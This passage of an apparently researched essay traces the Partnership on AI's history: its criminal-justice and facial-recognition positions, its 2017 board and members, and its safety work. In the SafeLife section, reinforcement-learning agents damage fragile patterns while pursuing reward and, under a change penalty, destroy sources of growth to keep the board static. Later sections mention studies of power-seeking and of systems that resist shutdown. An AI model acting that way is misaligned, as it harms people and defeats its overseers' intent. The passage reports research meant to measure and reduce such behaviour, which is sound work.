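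Partnership on AI's 2019 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice*, contains almost word for word the sentence that Ochigame quoted as the concession. Ochigame did not mention the stronger sentence just before it, which states that an overwhelming majority of the experts consulted thought current tools were "not ready for decisions to incarcerate human beings".

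The report also makes one of Ochigame's own arguments, that police records are a poor guide to what people have done. A tool meant to predict crime has to learn from data such as arrests, because nobody has a full record of crimes. This limitation hardly matters for bank robbery, since banks report nearly every case. But police arrest black Americans for possessing marijuana far more often than white Americans, although both groups use it at similar rates. A tool that learns from such arrests will tend to exaggerate the danger that black defendants pose. To correct this, designers would need a second source of data, such as surveys of crime victims, and an accepted way to check that the correction had worked. The Partnership knew of no tool whose designers had done this.

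Other requirements concern how courts use the scores. The Partnership wanted tools to show their uncertainty, because a 60% chance of reoffending means little if the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. It also wanted governments to refuse tools whose makers kept the methods secret. It argued that the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk are policy decisions, because they determine how many people go to jail.

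Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the group, recalled on his homepage that the members agreed on the requirements but not on whether courts should ever rely on such tools. The Partnership therefore said governments could either stop using the tools to detain people until the problems were solved, or try to improve them. It also advised governments to compare the tools with other possible reforms, not just with cash bail, and this broader comparison makes the first option easier to defend.

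The Media Lab researchers would still have disliked the second option. They feared that an industry-backed list of improvements would make the tools respectable, and there is some evidence that it did. Four days after the report came out, Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) welcomed it and agreed with its principles. Arnold Ventures is a philanthropy with its own pretrial tool, which InsideSources said 40 jurisdictions were using. But the report could also be cited against the tools. InsideSources presented it as big technology companies opposing them, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a critic of the tools, said in the press release that no jurisdiction was close to meeting the requirements. Many members of the Partnership had themselves worried that officials would set standards "with the aim of being easy to meet".

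Ochigame also argued that company money had shaped research on AI ethics, and named AI Now, which Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded. But Partnership on AI cites a December 2018 comment on California's proposed court rules in which AI Now, Upturn and other groups argued that a score cannot show whether a particular person needs to be in jail. In this case, at least, the funding did not keep AI Now from opposing the use of scores to detain people.

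The Partnership later took a firmer position. In April 2020 it published "Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used", about a risk-assessment tool used in American federal prisons. Ochigame's article had come out four months earlier, so outside criticism may have had some effect.

*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a collection that reprints Ochigame's essay, quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who describes ethics washing as a trap in which "genuine action gets replaced by superficial promises". The 2019 report is too detailed and too critical to be a superficial promise. But its recommendations were for courts, legislators and the makers of risk-assessment tools, and required nothing of Amazon, Facebook or Microsoft, so it is poor evidence that the Partnership would criticise its funders' products.

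### Facial recognition and Access Now

Facial recognition is a harder test, because the founding companies did have a stake in it. Some of the Partnership's members also wanted governments to ban it, whereas the companies preferred milder rules. Ochigame's article distinguishes three possibilities for any technology:

1. no legal regulation, so that ethical principles remain voluntary
2. moderate regulation, which requires technical adjustments that do little damage to profits
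3. restrictive regulation, which limits or bans the technology

Ochigame thought that the industry generally supported having no legal regulation or moderate regulation, and opposed restrictive rules or bans. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that would require tests for bias. Large firms may prefer moderate rules to none, because they can more easily afford compliance specialists. On this view, the companies wanted to avoid bans more than regulation in general.

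The Partnership's 2019 report focused on pretrial tools, which are used in bail decisions. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, said that this focus was a conscious decision. VentureBeat, a technology news site, called the report one of the Partnership's first public and declarative actions, and noted that the sale of facial recognition seemed to have attracted more headlines.

Access Now, an international digital-rights group, joined later that year, writing in its announcement that ethical principles could "only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. It resigned in October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" and wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It had also concluded that the Partnership's work was incompatible with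 its call for an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

VentureBeat reported that the Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but had taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, were among its best-known sellers. Three other members, the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported bans on it.

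Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" as a result of taking part. For example, Facebook and Microsoft had joined a deepfake-detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She also mentioned the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

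Access Now's disappointment was partly predictable, since it wanted enforceable rules and had joined an organisation that could not make any. Its complaint about the companies is stronger. Lyons had every reason to give a good counterexample but offered a weak one, a contest to detect deepfakes. In June 2020, during large protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to the police. Public pressure apparently had more effect on them than their membership of the Partnership did.

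The two cases fit Ochigame's theory, since the Partnership criticised a technology that its major companies did not sell and stayed neutral on one that they did. But these are only two cases, and there is no evidence that a company blocked a statement on facial recognition. A company may not have needed to, because an organisation that seeks agreement between firms that sell a product and groups that want to ban it will often end up taking no position, which suits the sellers.

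### The option of not building

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), found a similar limit in the Partnership's founding texts. They compared seven public statements on ethical AI, including the tenets and the pillar on labour. According to the pillar, AI will "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market, which leaves only the question of how to adapt. Greene and colleagues also noticed that the Partnership treated experts separately from everyone else with an interest in AI, a difference they summed up as "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them."

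The only firm limit they found in the Partnership's texts was the tenet opposing uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. Otherwise, the remedy for a harmful system was to design a better one. Business decisions, such as whether to sell a system at all, received less scrutiny than design.

None of the seven statements offered "not building" as a real alternative. The Toronto Declaration came closest, advising that companies "should consider not deploying" a system whose risks were too high or impossible to reduce. Representatives of human-rights groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, had drafted that declaration. Because even these groups stopped short of demanding a prohibition, the Partnership's cautious wording is only weak evidence of a commercial motive.

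### What this implies about long-term safety

The comparison also included OpenAI, whose charter deals with systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Greene and colleagues found OpenAI no more willing than the others to rule anything out. Voluntary promises about long-term safety are therefore open to the same objection as voluntary promises about fairness. A pillar on superintelligence would have bound the companies no more than the other pillars did.

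If the companies also diluted the work on bias and surveillance, then near-term ethics did not benefit from the absence of long-term safety. This weakens the theory that near-term ethics was the industry's answer to fears of superintelligence, at least if the theory implies that one cause gained at the other's expense. The founders could still have wanted to calm the public, since even weak work on ethics might draw attention away from the risk of extinction, but such work would have done little for people harmed by existing systems.

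Fear of regulation only partly explains why the agenda left out superintelligence. Musk had combined his warnings with a call for regulatory oversight, so companies that wanted to avoid oversight had some reason to avoid the subject. But discrimination and job losses could also lead to new laws, sooner and more easily, and the founders put both on the agenda. Fear of regulation better explains why the tenets and pillars never mention weapons or surveillance, an omission that the argument from urgency could not explain. Campaigners wanted to ban some of these uses outright, and armies and police forces were willing to pay for them.

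## What the admissions of 2017 changed

In 2017 the Partnership on AI grew from its five founding companies to 53 member organisations, 34 of them nonprofits or university groups. The new members included human-rights campaigners, privacy specialists and some of the researchers best known for worrying about superintelligence. This growth does not by itself mean that the Partnership worked on different problems or that outsiders could overrule the companies.

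### Six outsiders on the board

On 27 January the Partnership announced that Apple had joined and that a board of twelve would oversee its work. The announcement, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group*, gave all the directors equal voting rights. Apple's director was Tom Gruber, who worked on its voice assistant, Siri. He joined Horvitz, Rossi, LeCun, Herbrich and Corrado on the company side. The other six came from outside the companies:

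| Director | Organisation | Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Machine learning and AI safety |
| Jason Furman | Peterson Institute for International Economics | Economics; former chief economic adviser to President Obama |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | AAAI and Arizona State University | AI research |
| Deirdre Mulligan | University of California, Berkeley | Law and technology |
| Carol Rose | ACLU of Massachusetts | Civil liberties |
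| Eric Sears | MacArthur Foundation | Philanthropy |

Horvitz said the Partnership's board had chosen the newcomers for their expertise in civil rights, economics and open research, according to Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017), a reprint of a Quartz article. He didn't list safety, but he almost certainly knew about Amodei's work on it. Two months earlier he had cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in his Senate testimony, and Amodei was the paper's first author. Kambhampati, the other AI researcher among the six, had told NPR that he hoped the group would focus on current and short-term concerns.

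Nextgov also reported that the new directors' organisations were "not officially affiliated yet". Later membership lists support this. By 16 May, Partnership on AI counted AAAI, the ACLU and OpenAI as existing partners. Neither the May nor the October list includes the MacArthur Foundation, the Peterson Institute or, apart from one research centre, Berkeley. Furman, Mulligan and Sears therefore seem to have served as individuals.

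Rose explained her reasons most fully. She wanted people who develop AI to think about human rights and civil liberties, and asked whether they would build systems that repeat society's biases and serve "the 1% but not the 99%". She said she would leave if the Partnership proved toothless. In a statement for the Partnership, she welcomed "a seat at the table" with the scientists and companies who would shape the technology. Sears also mentioned civil rights and civil liberties, along with security.

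Furman, by contrast, was concerned that American productivity was growing too slowly. He wanted more AI, but thought "we're only going to have it more if people are comfortable with it". This is close to the theory that the Partnership existed to reassure people, though Furman was an economist who had just left government. It fits the theory about regulation less well, because he thought making people comfortable would take public policy as well as best practices. Gruber's statement for Apple, quoted by CIO Dive, was more commercial. He thought taking part would benefit Apple, its customers and the industry, and mentioned consumers' privacy and security.

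OpenAI's reasons for joining are the hardest to establish. Its co-founder Greg Brockman had hoped at the launch that nonprofits would become "first-class members", but that does not explain what he wanted to do with the role. AFP named Amodei as a director just after describing Musk's fear that highly advanced AI might act without supervision or fall under the control of a few people, but it did not report that OpenAI had joined because of that fear. Amodei's earlier research is better evidence that he would have raised safety on the board, though there is no public record of what he said there.

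### New partners and plans in May

Twenty-two more organisations joined on 16 May. Eight were companies, including Intel, Sony and the consultancy McKinsey, and fourteen were nonprofits. Nonprofits then outnumbered companies by 17 to 15, counting Google and DeepMind separately, as the Partnership did.

Some of these admissions had been likely since the launch. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, one of the fourteen, ends his endorsement on the Partnership's website with "We are looking forward to joining it" (Partnership on AI). Bostrom, whose institute also joined in May, had endorsed the Partnership in September 2016.

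Axios (2017) thought the arrival of so many advocacy groups showed that AI was "on a collision course with questions about privacy and discrimination". The groups' own statements mostly agree. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Joins Leading Civil Society Groups, Academics and Companies* offered help with data ethics and transparency, and raised the question of whether AI would need new privacy standards. Partnership on AI's *Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF)*, a member profile, lists privacy, free speech and protection from discriminatory decisions, and mentions safety only "from a computer security perspective".

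Data & Society described AI as surrounded by "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety", criticising both the industry's promises and the public's fears. The institute hoped that research on how people actually use the technology would lead to better policy and design.

Only two of the fourteen, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, had a strong interest in advanced AI. The institute planned to work on safety-critical AI, while the centre studies the effects of AI from the present to the distant future. The centre's director, Stephen Cave, told the University of Cambridge that it shared the aim of making AI "safe, responsible and fair" and that he hoped to find new allies. At the centre's launch the previous October, Hawking had said powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

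The enlarged board had recently held a two-day retreat in Chicago, where it agreed on four initiatives, according to Partnership on AI:

- working groups on particular topics and industries, to research and write best practices
- a fellowship for people at nonprofits who wanted to work on AI and society
- a best-paper prize, called "AI, People, and Society", across several research conferences
- a series of "AI Grand Challenges" to encourage ambitious projects

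These were the first plans the Partnership announced after the outside directors joined the board, so they are the best early evidence of what difference those directors made. The fellowship was the most useful of the plans to civil-society groups. The board did not say who had proposed it, and it still had to be launched. Eleven months later, Lyons told Congress that a wider programme of support for such groups was still at an early stage.

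The grand challenges, the only initiative described as long-term, were meant to use AI to address "some of the most pressing long-term social and societal issues". The phrase refers to problems that AI might help solve rather than to dangers from AI. Researchers could have proposed a challenge on controlling advanced systems, but it would have fit awkwardly in a series about the benefits of AI.

None of the board's three guests in Chicago was known for work on long-term safety. James Manyika directed the McKinsey Global Institute, which studied automation and jobs. Julia Angwin had led ProPublica's investigation of racial bias in the risk scores that American courts used. Sendhil Mullainathan was a Harvard economist who had studied discrimination in hiring. The choice of guests is only weak evidence that the board was neglecting long-term safety, since Amodei was already a director and could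 speak about it himself.

### Lyons and the autumn entrants

The Partnership had no executive director until 17 October, when it appointed Terah Lyons. As a policy adviser at the White House, she had helped run the project that produced the 2016 report on the future of AI, and she had then been a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation. The White House report had discussed general AI, so Lyons knew the subject, but the article she published on her appointment was about systems already in use. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director* quotes passages in which she worried that badly built systems might harm "already marginalized populations", and that people still lacked good ways to measure the effects of AI in medicine, insurance and criminal justice.

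On the same day, the Partnership on AI announced 21 more members, four of them companies. The other 17 included some of the industry's strongest critics. AI Now joined a year after Crawford, one of its leaders, criticised the Partnership in Nature. Amnesty International and Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, joined too.

Two of the 17 worked mainly on advanced AI. One was the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Earlier that year, Russell and three colleagues had published "The off-switch game", a paper about when a system will let a person switch it off.

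The other was the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference in January. Its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) describes a deliberate move towards more advanced systems. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, wrote that it was now focusing on what would happen if AI outperformed people at every cognitive task. In December the institute opened a grants competition on that problem, because it thought near-term safety research was by then more firmly established.

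The annual report covers the conference, a film about autonomous weapons and a prize for a Soviet naval officer who had helped prevent a nuclear war, but it does not mention joining the Partnership. An organisation may well leave routine memberships out of such a report, but the institute evidently did not consider this one of the year's main achievements. The institute was also funding research on advanced AI without waiting for the Partnership to fund it.

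### How many worked on long-term safety

The Partnership did not sort its members by interest, so any count of those focused on long-term safety depends on the rule used. The table applies a fairly strict rule to all 34 nonprofit and academic members. An organisation counts only if controlling much more capable AI systems was among its main declared aims in 2017, so having a few interested researchers is not enough.

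| Main concern | Members | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term safety | OpenAI, Future of Humanity Institute, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Future of Life Institute | 4 |
| Rights and privacy | ACLU, Amnesty International, Article 19, Center for Democracy & Technology, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Future of Privacy Forum, Human Rights Watch, Upturn | 8 |
| Ethics, policy and social effects of technology | AI Now, Centre for Internet and Society (India), Data & Society, Digital Asia Hub, Doteveryone, Hastings Center, Markkula Center, Oxford Internet Institute, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, University of Washington Tech Policy Lab | 10 |
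| Research, engineering or the AI industry in general | AAAI, Association for Computing Machinery, AI Forum of New Zealand, Allen Institute for AI, Fraunhofer IAO, an engineering department at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tufts human-robot interaction lab, UCL Engineering | 8 |
| Aid, prizes and philanthropy | Omidyar Network, UNICEF, XPRIZE Foundation | 3 |
| Present and long-term effects of AI together | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 1 |

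Four of the 34 members worked mainly on long-term safety, or five if the Leverhulme Centre is included. The two groups concerned with rights, ethics and social effects together had 18 members, just over half the total. Some of the other classifications are debatable. Upturn, for example, did research as well as advocacy. But reclassifying such organisations would not change the count for long-term safety.

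The proportion was low partly because the field was small. Hundreds of organisations worked on rights or technology policy in 2017, and perhaps a dozen on controlling advanced AI. The four that joined that year were among the best known, though MIRI and CSER were not among them. The founders would hardly have admitted Bostrom's institute or the organisers of the Asilomar conference if they had wanted to keep superintelligence out of the conversation. But the companies gave up little by admitting them, because ordinary members had no vote on the board.

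### Votes, staff and money

The directors' equal voting rights gave outsiders real but limited power. If the board decided by simple majority, a motion needed seven of the twelve votes. The six independent directors could then block a proposal by voting together, but they needed at least one company director's vote to pass one. The company directors were in the same position. A project on long-term safety or a critical report on a company's product would have needed support from both sides.

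The 43 organisations that joined in May and October did not receive board seats. The Partnership said their representatives would "support and work with" the board. In January it had planned an executive steering committee to commission and evaluate its work, but Lyons still had to set it up when she arrived in October. So for most of 2017, new members could offer advice but had no formal part in choosing projects.

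Members had more say once the Partnership started its working groups. In her 2018 testimony, Lyons said that members could choose which groups to join and each group had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a nonprofit. She promised that members would contribute to the Partnership's decisions but "never individually dictate" them.

She was franker about the difference in resources in a 2019 interview with VentureBeat. She acknowledged that people might see the Partnership as "a fig leaf for industry". She said that companies could not veto work for making them look bad, but that nonprofits needed money and other support to take part properly. A large company can send several employees to a series of meetings, while a small rights group may have only one person who understands the subject. The long-term safety institutes, most of which were small, would have had the same problem.

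The Partnership evidently had enough money in 2017 for a modest project on long-term safety. ProPublica's collection of its tax filings, *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, shows that it took in $7.45 million that year, all from contributions, and spent only $0.83 million. The Future of Life Institute spent about $2 million in the same year, most of it on research grants for keeping AI beneficial. A lack of staff is a better excuse, because the Partnership's 2017 filing lists pay only for Lyons, who started in the autumn. She told VentureBeat that the start had been slow because six fierce competitors first had to agree on a memorandum of understanding.

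The balance on the board may not have lasted. Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan appear in the 2017 filing but not in the 2018 one, which lists six directors from companies and three independents, Furman, Rose and Sears. In April 2018, Lyons described the board as equally balanced and named OpenAI and AAAI among the organisations on it. Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan most likely left later that year, and nobody had replaced them by the end of it.

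The filings are not entirely reliable. Rose is missing from the 2019 list, although she appears in those for 2018 and 2020. But if the 2018 list is complete, outsiders had lost their ability to block decisions by about the time the MIT Media Lab researchers were complaining that nonprofit members had no power. That complaint would then have been less of an exaggeration than it seems from the rules.

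### Effects on the agenda

The admissions clearly changed who took part, and the new board gave outsiders a share of the decisions for at least a year. There is much less evidence that the admissions changed the agenda. Fairness, transparency and jobs were among the founders' subjects in September 2016, before any advocacy group had joined. The words "containment" and "safety" entered the goals around the time the new directors arrived, but nobody has established who proposed them.

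The example of weapons shows that having a committed member, and even a sympathetic co-chair, was not enough to put a subject on the Partnership's agenda. Human Rights Watch, which joined in May, had helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Suleyman, one of the Partnership's two co-chairs, signed an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons that year with over a hundred other leaders of AI companies, as the Future of Life Institute reported. Yet the Partnership's announcements in May and October did not mention weapons.

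Four organisations that cared about long-term safety had joined, and one of them had a director on the board, but the Partnership announced no project on the subject in 2017. The four organisations gained regular contact with researchers at Amazon, Apple, Facebook and other companies. That contact could have been valuable even without a formal project, though its value would have been hard for outsiders to see.

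The 2017 admissions did more for near-term ethics than for long-term safety. Far more of the new members worked on near-term ethics, and they brought experience of courts, privacy law and discrimination that the companies' AI researchers mostly lacked. They also made it easier for the Partnership to criticise a technology in detail, as it did with risk-assessment tools in 2019. After the admissions, the Partnership appointed Peter Eckersley, formerly of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, as its first director of research.

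The difference is clearest on the board. Partnership on AI's list of directors from about 2021 shows companies and outsiders evenly balanced again, if Google and DeepMind count as one company. Rose was still a director, and Angela Glover Blackwell of PolicyLink, which works on racial and economic equality, had joined her. OpenAI no longer had a seat, and the other three long-term safety organisations had none.

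## What the Partnership did about safety after 2017

The Partnership began its first project on safety in 2018, when it set up three working groups. One dealt with safety-critical AI, which gave members who cared about long-term safety an obvious place to take part.

### The working group and its charter

Of the other two groups, one dealt with jobs and the economy and the other with fair, transparent and accountable AI. More than 150 people took part in the three groups, according to Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters*. The safety group's co-chairs were Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Ashish Kapoor, a researcher at Microsoft. Neither came from OpenAI or from the institutes that worked mainly on advanced AI. DeepMind had its own long-term safety researchers, but it supplied a co-chair for the fairness group.

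The members wrote the charters themselves. Their *Safety-Critical AI* charter described the safety of AI as "an urgent short-term question", with examples from medicine, transport, engineering and computer security. It also called safety "a pressing longer-term question", because people would need new social and technical foundations as AI became "more capable across various domains".

The charter goes further than anything in the tenets or pillars. A system that is capable across many domains is close to what researchers mean by general AI, which the founders had not mentioned. The charter is therefore the best documentary evidence that the Partnership's agenda included long-term safety, but it dates from after the 2017 admissions and is weak evidence of what the five companies wanted in 2016.

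The plans were less ambitious than the introduction. The members wanted to study attacks on AI systems already in use, ways to measure safety and predictability, computer security, and how people behave around AI. They might produce best practices, datasets, benchmarks, test environments, contests, or risk models for particular kinds of AI. In their launch notice, they also suggested a toolkit for engineers and an assessment of existing safety-critical systems. Much of this could help with advanced AI, but the members planned no work specifically on systems that resist correction or deceive their operators.

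Eckersley worked at a digital-rights group but was also interested in advanced AI. After he joined the Partnership's staff, he argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) that an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function, meaning a rule that gives every outcome a single number. He treated weapons, bail decisions, the rationing of medical care and open-ended autonomous AI as versions of one problem, because each may require a system to weigh some people's lives or welfare against others'.

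Philosophers have proved that some sets of plausible principles about welfare rank outcomes in a circle, so that B might be better than A, C better than B, and A better than C. No utility function can satisfy all three comparisons. Eckersley proposed that an AI system should treat some of them as uncertain, and proved that it must do this for at least two. If only the comparison between A and C were uncertain, the other two would settle it by implying that C is better than A. When a choice was uncertain, the system could ask a person or look for a better option. Eckersley said these were his own views, not the Partnership's, but they show that someone seriously interested in alignment was helping to run its safety work.

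### SafeLife

The Partnership's most direct contribution to alignment research was SafeLife, an environment for testing whether AI systems avoid side effects. A side effect here is harm that a system causes while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to. The Partnership's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* gives the example of a household robot that fetches coffee. Its owner wants the coffee quickly, but doesn't want the robot to step on the cat or rob a grocery store for beans.

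Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) based the environment in *SafeLife 1.0* on the Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells that the mathematician John Conway invented. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate or spread, so a small change in one place can have large effects elsewhere.

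SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and can create or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it creates in a blue target area, one point for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. The reward for a step from board *s* to board *s′* is *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*), where *V*(*s*) is the number of points board *s* is worth, so the agent loses the points it earned if its work is later undone.

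The board also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the score, so an agent trying to score quickly will tend to destroy them. Wainwright and Eckersley did not let designers train agents with a special penalty for damaging green cells, because those agents would have learned only to pass the test, not to be careful in general.

To measure the damage, they compared the board with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Chaotic patterns can look very different from one moment to the next, so they ran both versions for another 1,000 steps and averaged the positions of the cells. They then calculated the earth mover's distance between the two averages, which measures how much work it would take to rearrange one into the other. Moving a cell by *d* squares adds tanh(*d*/5) to the score, which is about 0.2 for one square and approaches 1 for long distances. A cell that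 has disappeared adds 1, and a perfectly safe agent would score zero.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a standard reinforcement learning method, in which an agent learns from rewards. Some agents received only the task reward, while others also received a penalty for each cell that differed from its state at the start of the level. The table shows average results over 100 levels, with ten attempts at each. Both scores are fractions of the maximum possible.

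| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Task performance | Damage to green patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing patterns, stable board | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Removing patterns, stable board | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Removing patterns, stable board | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Creating patterns, stable board | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Creating patterns, stable board | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Creating patterns, stable board | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
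| Removing patterns, random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Removing patterns, random growth | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Removing patterns, random growth | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Agents trained without a penalty for side effects did a lot of damage. Their side effects fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as they learned to focus on their goals, but after that they became more skilful without becoming safer. The penalty reduced the damage, but when it was large, the agents often did too little to finish the task.

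On boards where yellow patterns grow and change at random, the penalty also caused a new kind of damage. Without a penalty, the agents' measured effect on these patterns was 0.09, about what chance alone would produce. With a penalty of 0.5, it rose to 0.91. The agents were penalized for every change to the board, including natural ones, so they had a reason to destroy the sources of growth and keep everything as it was.

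These toy problems are relevant to much more capable systems, because a rule that stops the wrong kind of change does more harm when a more powerful system enforces it. Other researchers soon used the environment. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested a method in which an agent also preserves its ability to pursue one other goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) included the same experiments in a study of how to stop AI systems from gaining more power than they need, a central problem in long-term safety.

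In October 2020 the Partnership turned SafeLife into a public competition and told entrants that side effects had "both short and long-term implications". People could play the same levels, and the best AI agents scored far below them on safety. By then Eckersley was an independent researcher. Wainwright and Eckersley had planned to extend the environment to other safety problems, but Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* page lists only two posts, the launch in December 2019 and the competition ten months later. SafeLife shows that the agenda had room for alignment research, but the Partnership apparently did not continue the work for long.

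### When to publish dangerous research

The Partnership's work on publication began with OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to announce GPT-2 without releasing the full version. GPT-2 was a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI was concerned that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity, whereas people who worked on AI policy were mostly positive, according to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*. OpenAI released larger versions in stages until November.

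In early March the Partnership and OpenAI held a dinner for AI researchers and others in the field. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes how the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish invented breakthroughs, such as a system that found software vulnerabilities automatically. The guests noted that if one laboratory kept its work secret, another might publish something similar within months, so a review might only give people time to prepare defences. Several also thought it was easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it.

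A survey of 20 researchers found no agreement on how openly to publish. Some wanted to publish openly in almost all cases, some favoured a review before publication, and others preferred to share risky work only within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication at all, laboratories should follow common rules.

In May 2021, the Partnership published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It advised researchers to report the purpose and likely consequences of their work and the computing power used, and to discuss consequences routinely. It advised research managers to consider consequences earlier and to commend people who pointed out risks. It also asked conferences and journals to make consequences part of peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers.

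Most of its examples were current problems, such as facial recognition and fake videos, but the Partnership knew that deciding whether to publish matters more as AI becomes more capable. Its job notice *Publication Norms Research Fellow* described publication as a way of reducing "the risks of increasingly advanced systems". The Partnership also studied how biologists and nuclear scientists handle dangerous knowledge, and suggested that AI researchers might one day grade their work by risk, as biological laboratories do.

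The Partnership's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* acknowledges the danger that companies will use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and gives the example of a firm that protects its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". The recommendations may still have influenced at least one founding company, because the Partnership reports that Meta, formerly Facebook, cited them when it released its OPT-175B language model in 2022. A citation is a modest result, but unlike the report on bail decisions, it concerns how Meta handled its own technology.

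### The AI Incident Database

In November 2020 the Partnership launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Sean McGregor, who represented the member organisation XPRIZE, led the project. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), McGregor argued that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody recorded them, whereas aviation had become safer partly by collecting records of accidents.

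Each incident in the database can have several reports, most of them news articles. A company about to release a translation service, for example, could search for earlier failures and find the case of a man whom police reportedly arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The database opened with more than 1,000 reports and had over 3,300 by 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) used a copy downloaded in January 2025, which covered 874 incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) calls it one of the two most prominent databases of this kind.

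The database is probably the Partnership's most lasting work on safety. It covers discrimination as well as accidents, so it doesn't belong solely to near-term ethics or long-term safety. It is less useful for preparing for the worst outcomes. People in aviation can learn from crashes because the industry survives them, but nobody could learn from an AI failure that caused human extinction. Records of smaller failures could still give warning if advanced systems first fail in minor ways.

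### How safety compared with the rest

The table roughly compares safety with the Partnership's other subjects by counting the projects and plans that the Partnership chose to report in its 2019 and 2020 annual reports. Work on documenting how companies build AI systems counts as transparency, and work on diversity in the AI industry counts as fairness.

| What the Partnership listed | Safety | Fairness and transparency | Labour | Media | Other |
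| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main joint projects, 2019 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In-house research, 2019 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjects for 2020 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fellowships planned for 2020 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Results by issue area, 2020 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Safety accounts for four of the 26 entries, and fairness and transparency for 14. This supports the view that the Partnership put present harms first. But labour, which had been a prominent subject since 2016, accounts for only two. The Partnership therefore did less on both labour and long-term safety than its early documents suggested.

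The count is crude because it gives a fellowship the same weight as a major report, and some projects could go in another column. The two safety results for 2020 were a workshop on the consequences of AI research and the SafeLife competition. The count excludes the incident database because the Partnership described it elsewhere in the report. The Partnership also put a joint report on verifying claims about AI development under documentation, although that subject also matters for controlling advanced AI.

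The Partnership on AI's 2019 report, *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020), mentions its safety work so briefly that a reader could easily miss it. SafeLife gets half a sentence, as research on "tools that enable safe interaction and good performance in high stakes environments". The Partnership's plans for 2020 included benchmarks for "responsible and safe AI", but its two examples were detecting fake videos and resisting inputs designed to fool an AI system.

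The Partnership projected revenue of $8.14 million for 2019, but neither report divides spending or staff by subject. The only relevant detail is that DeepMind paid for a fellowship on diversity and inclusion. DeepMind already did its own long-term safety research, so it needed the Partnership less for that. Other companies with their own safety researchers may also have seen the Partnership as a place for questions on which they needed outside help.

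### The Frontier Model Forum and the 2023 guidance

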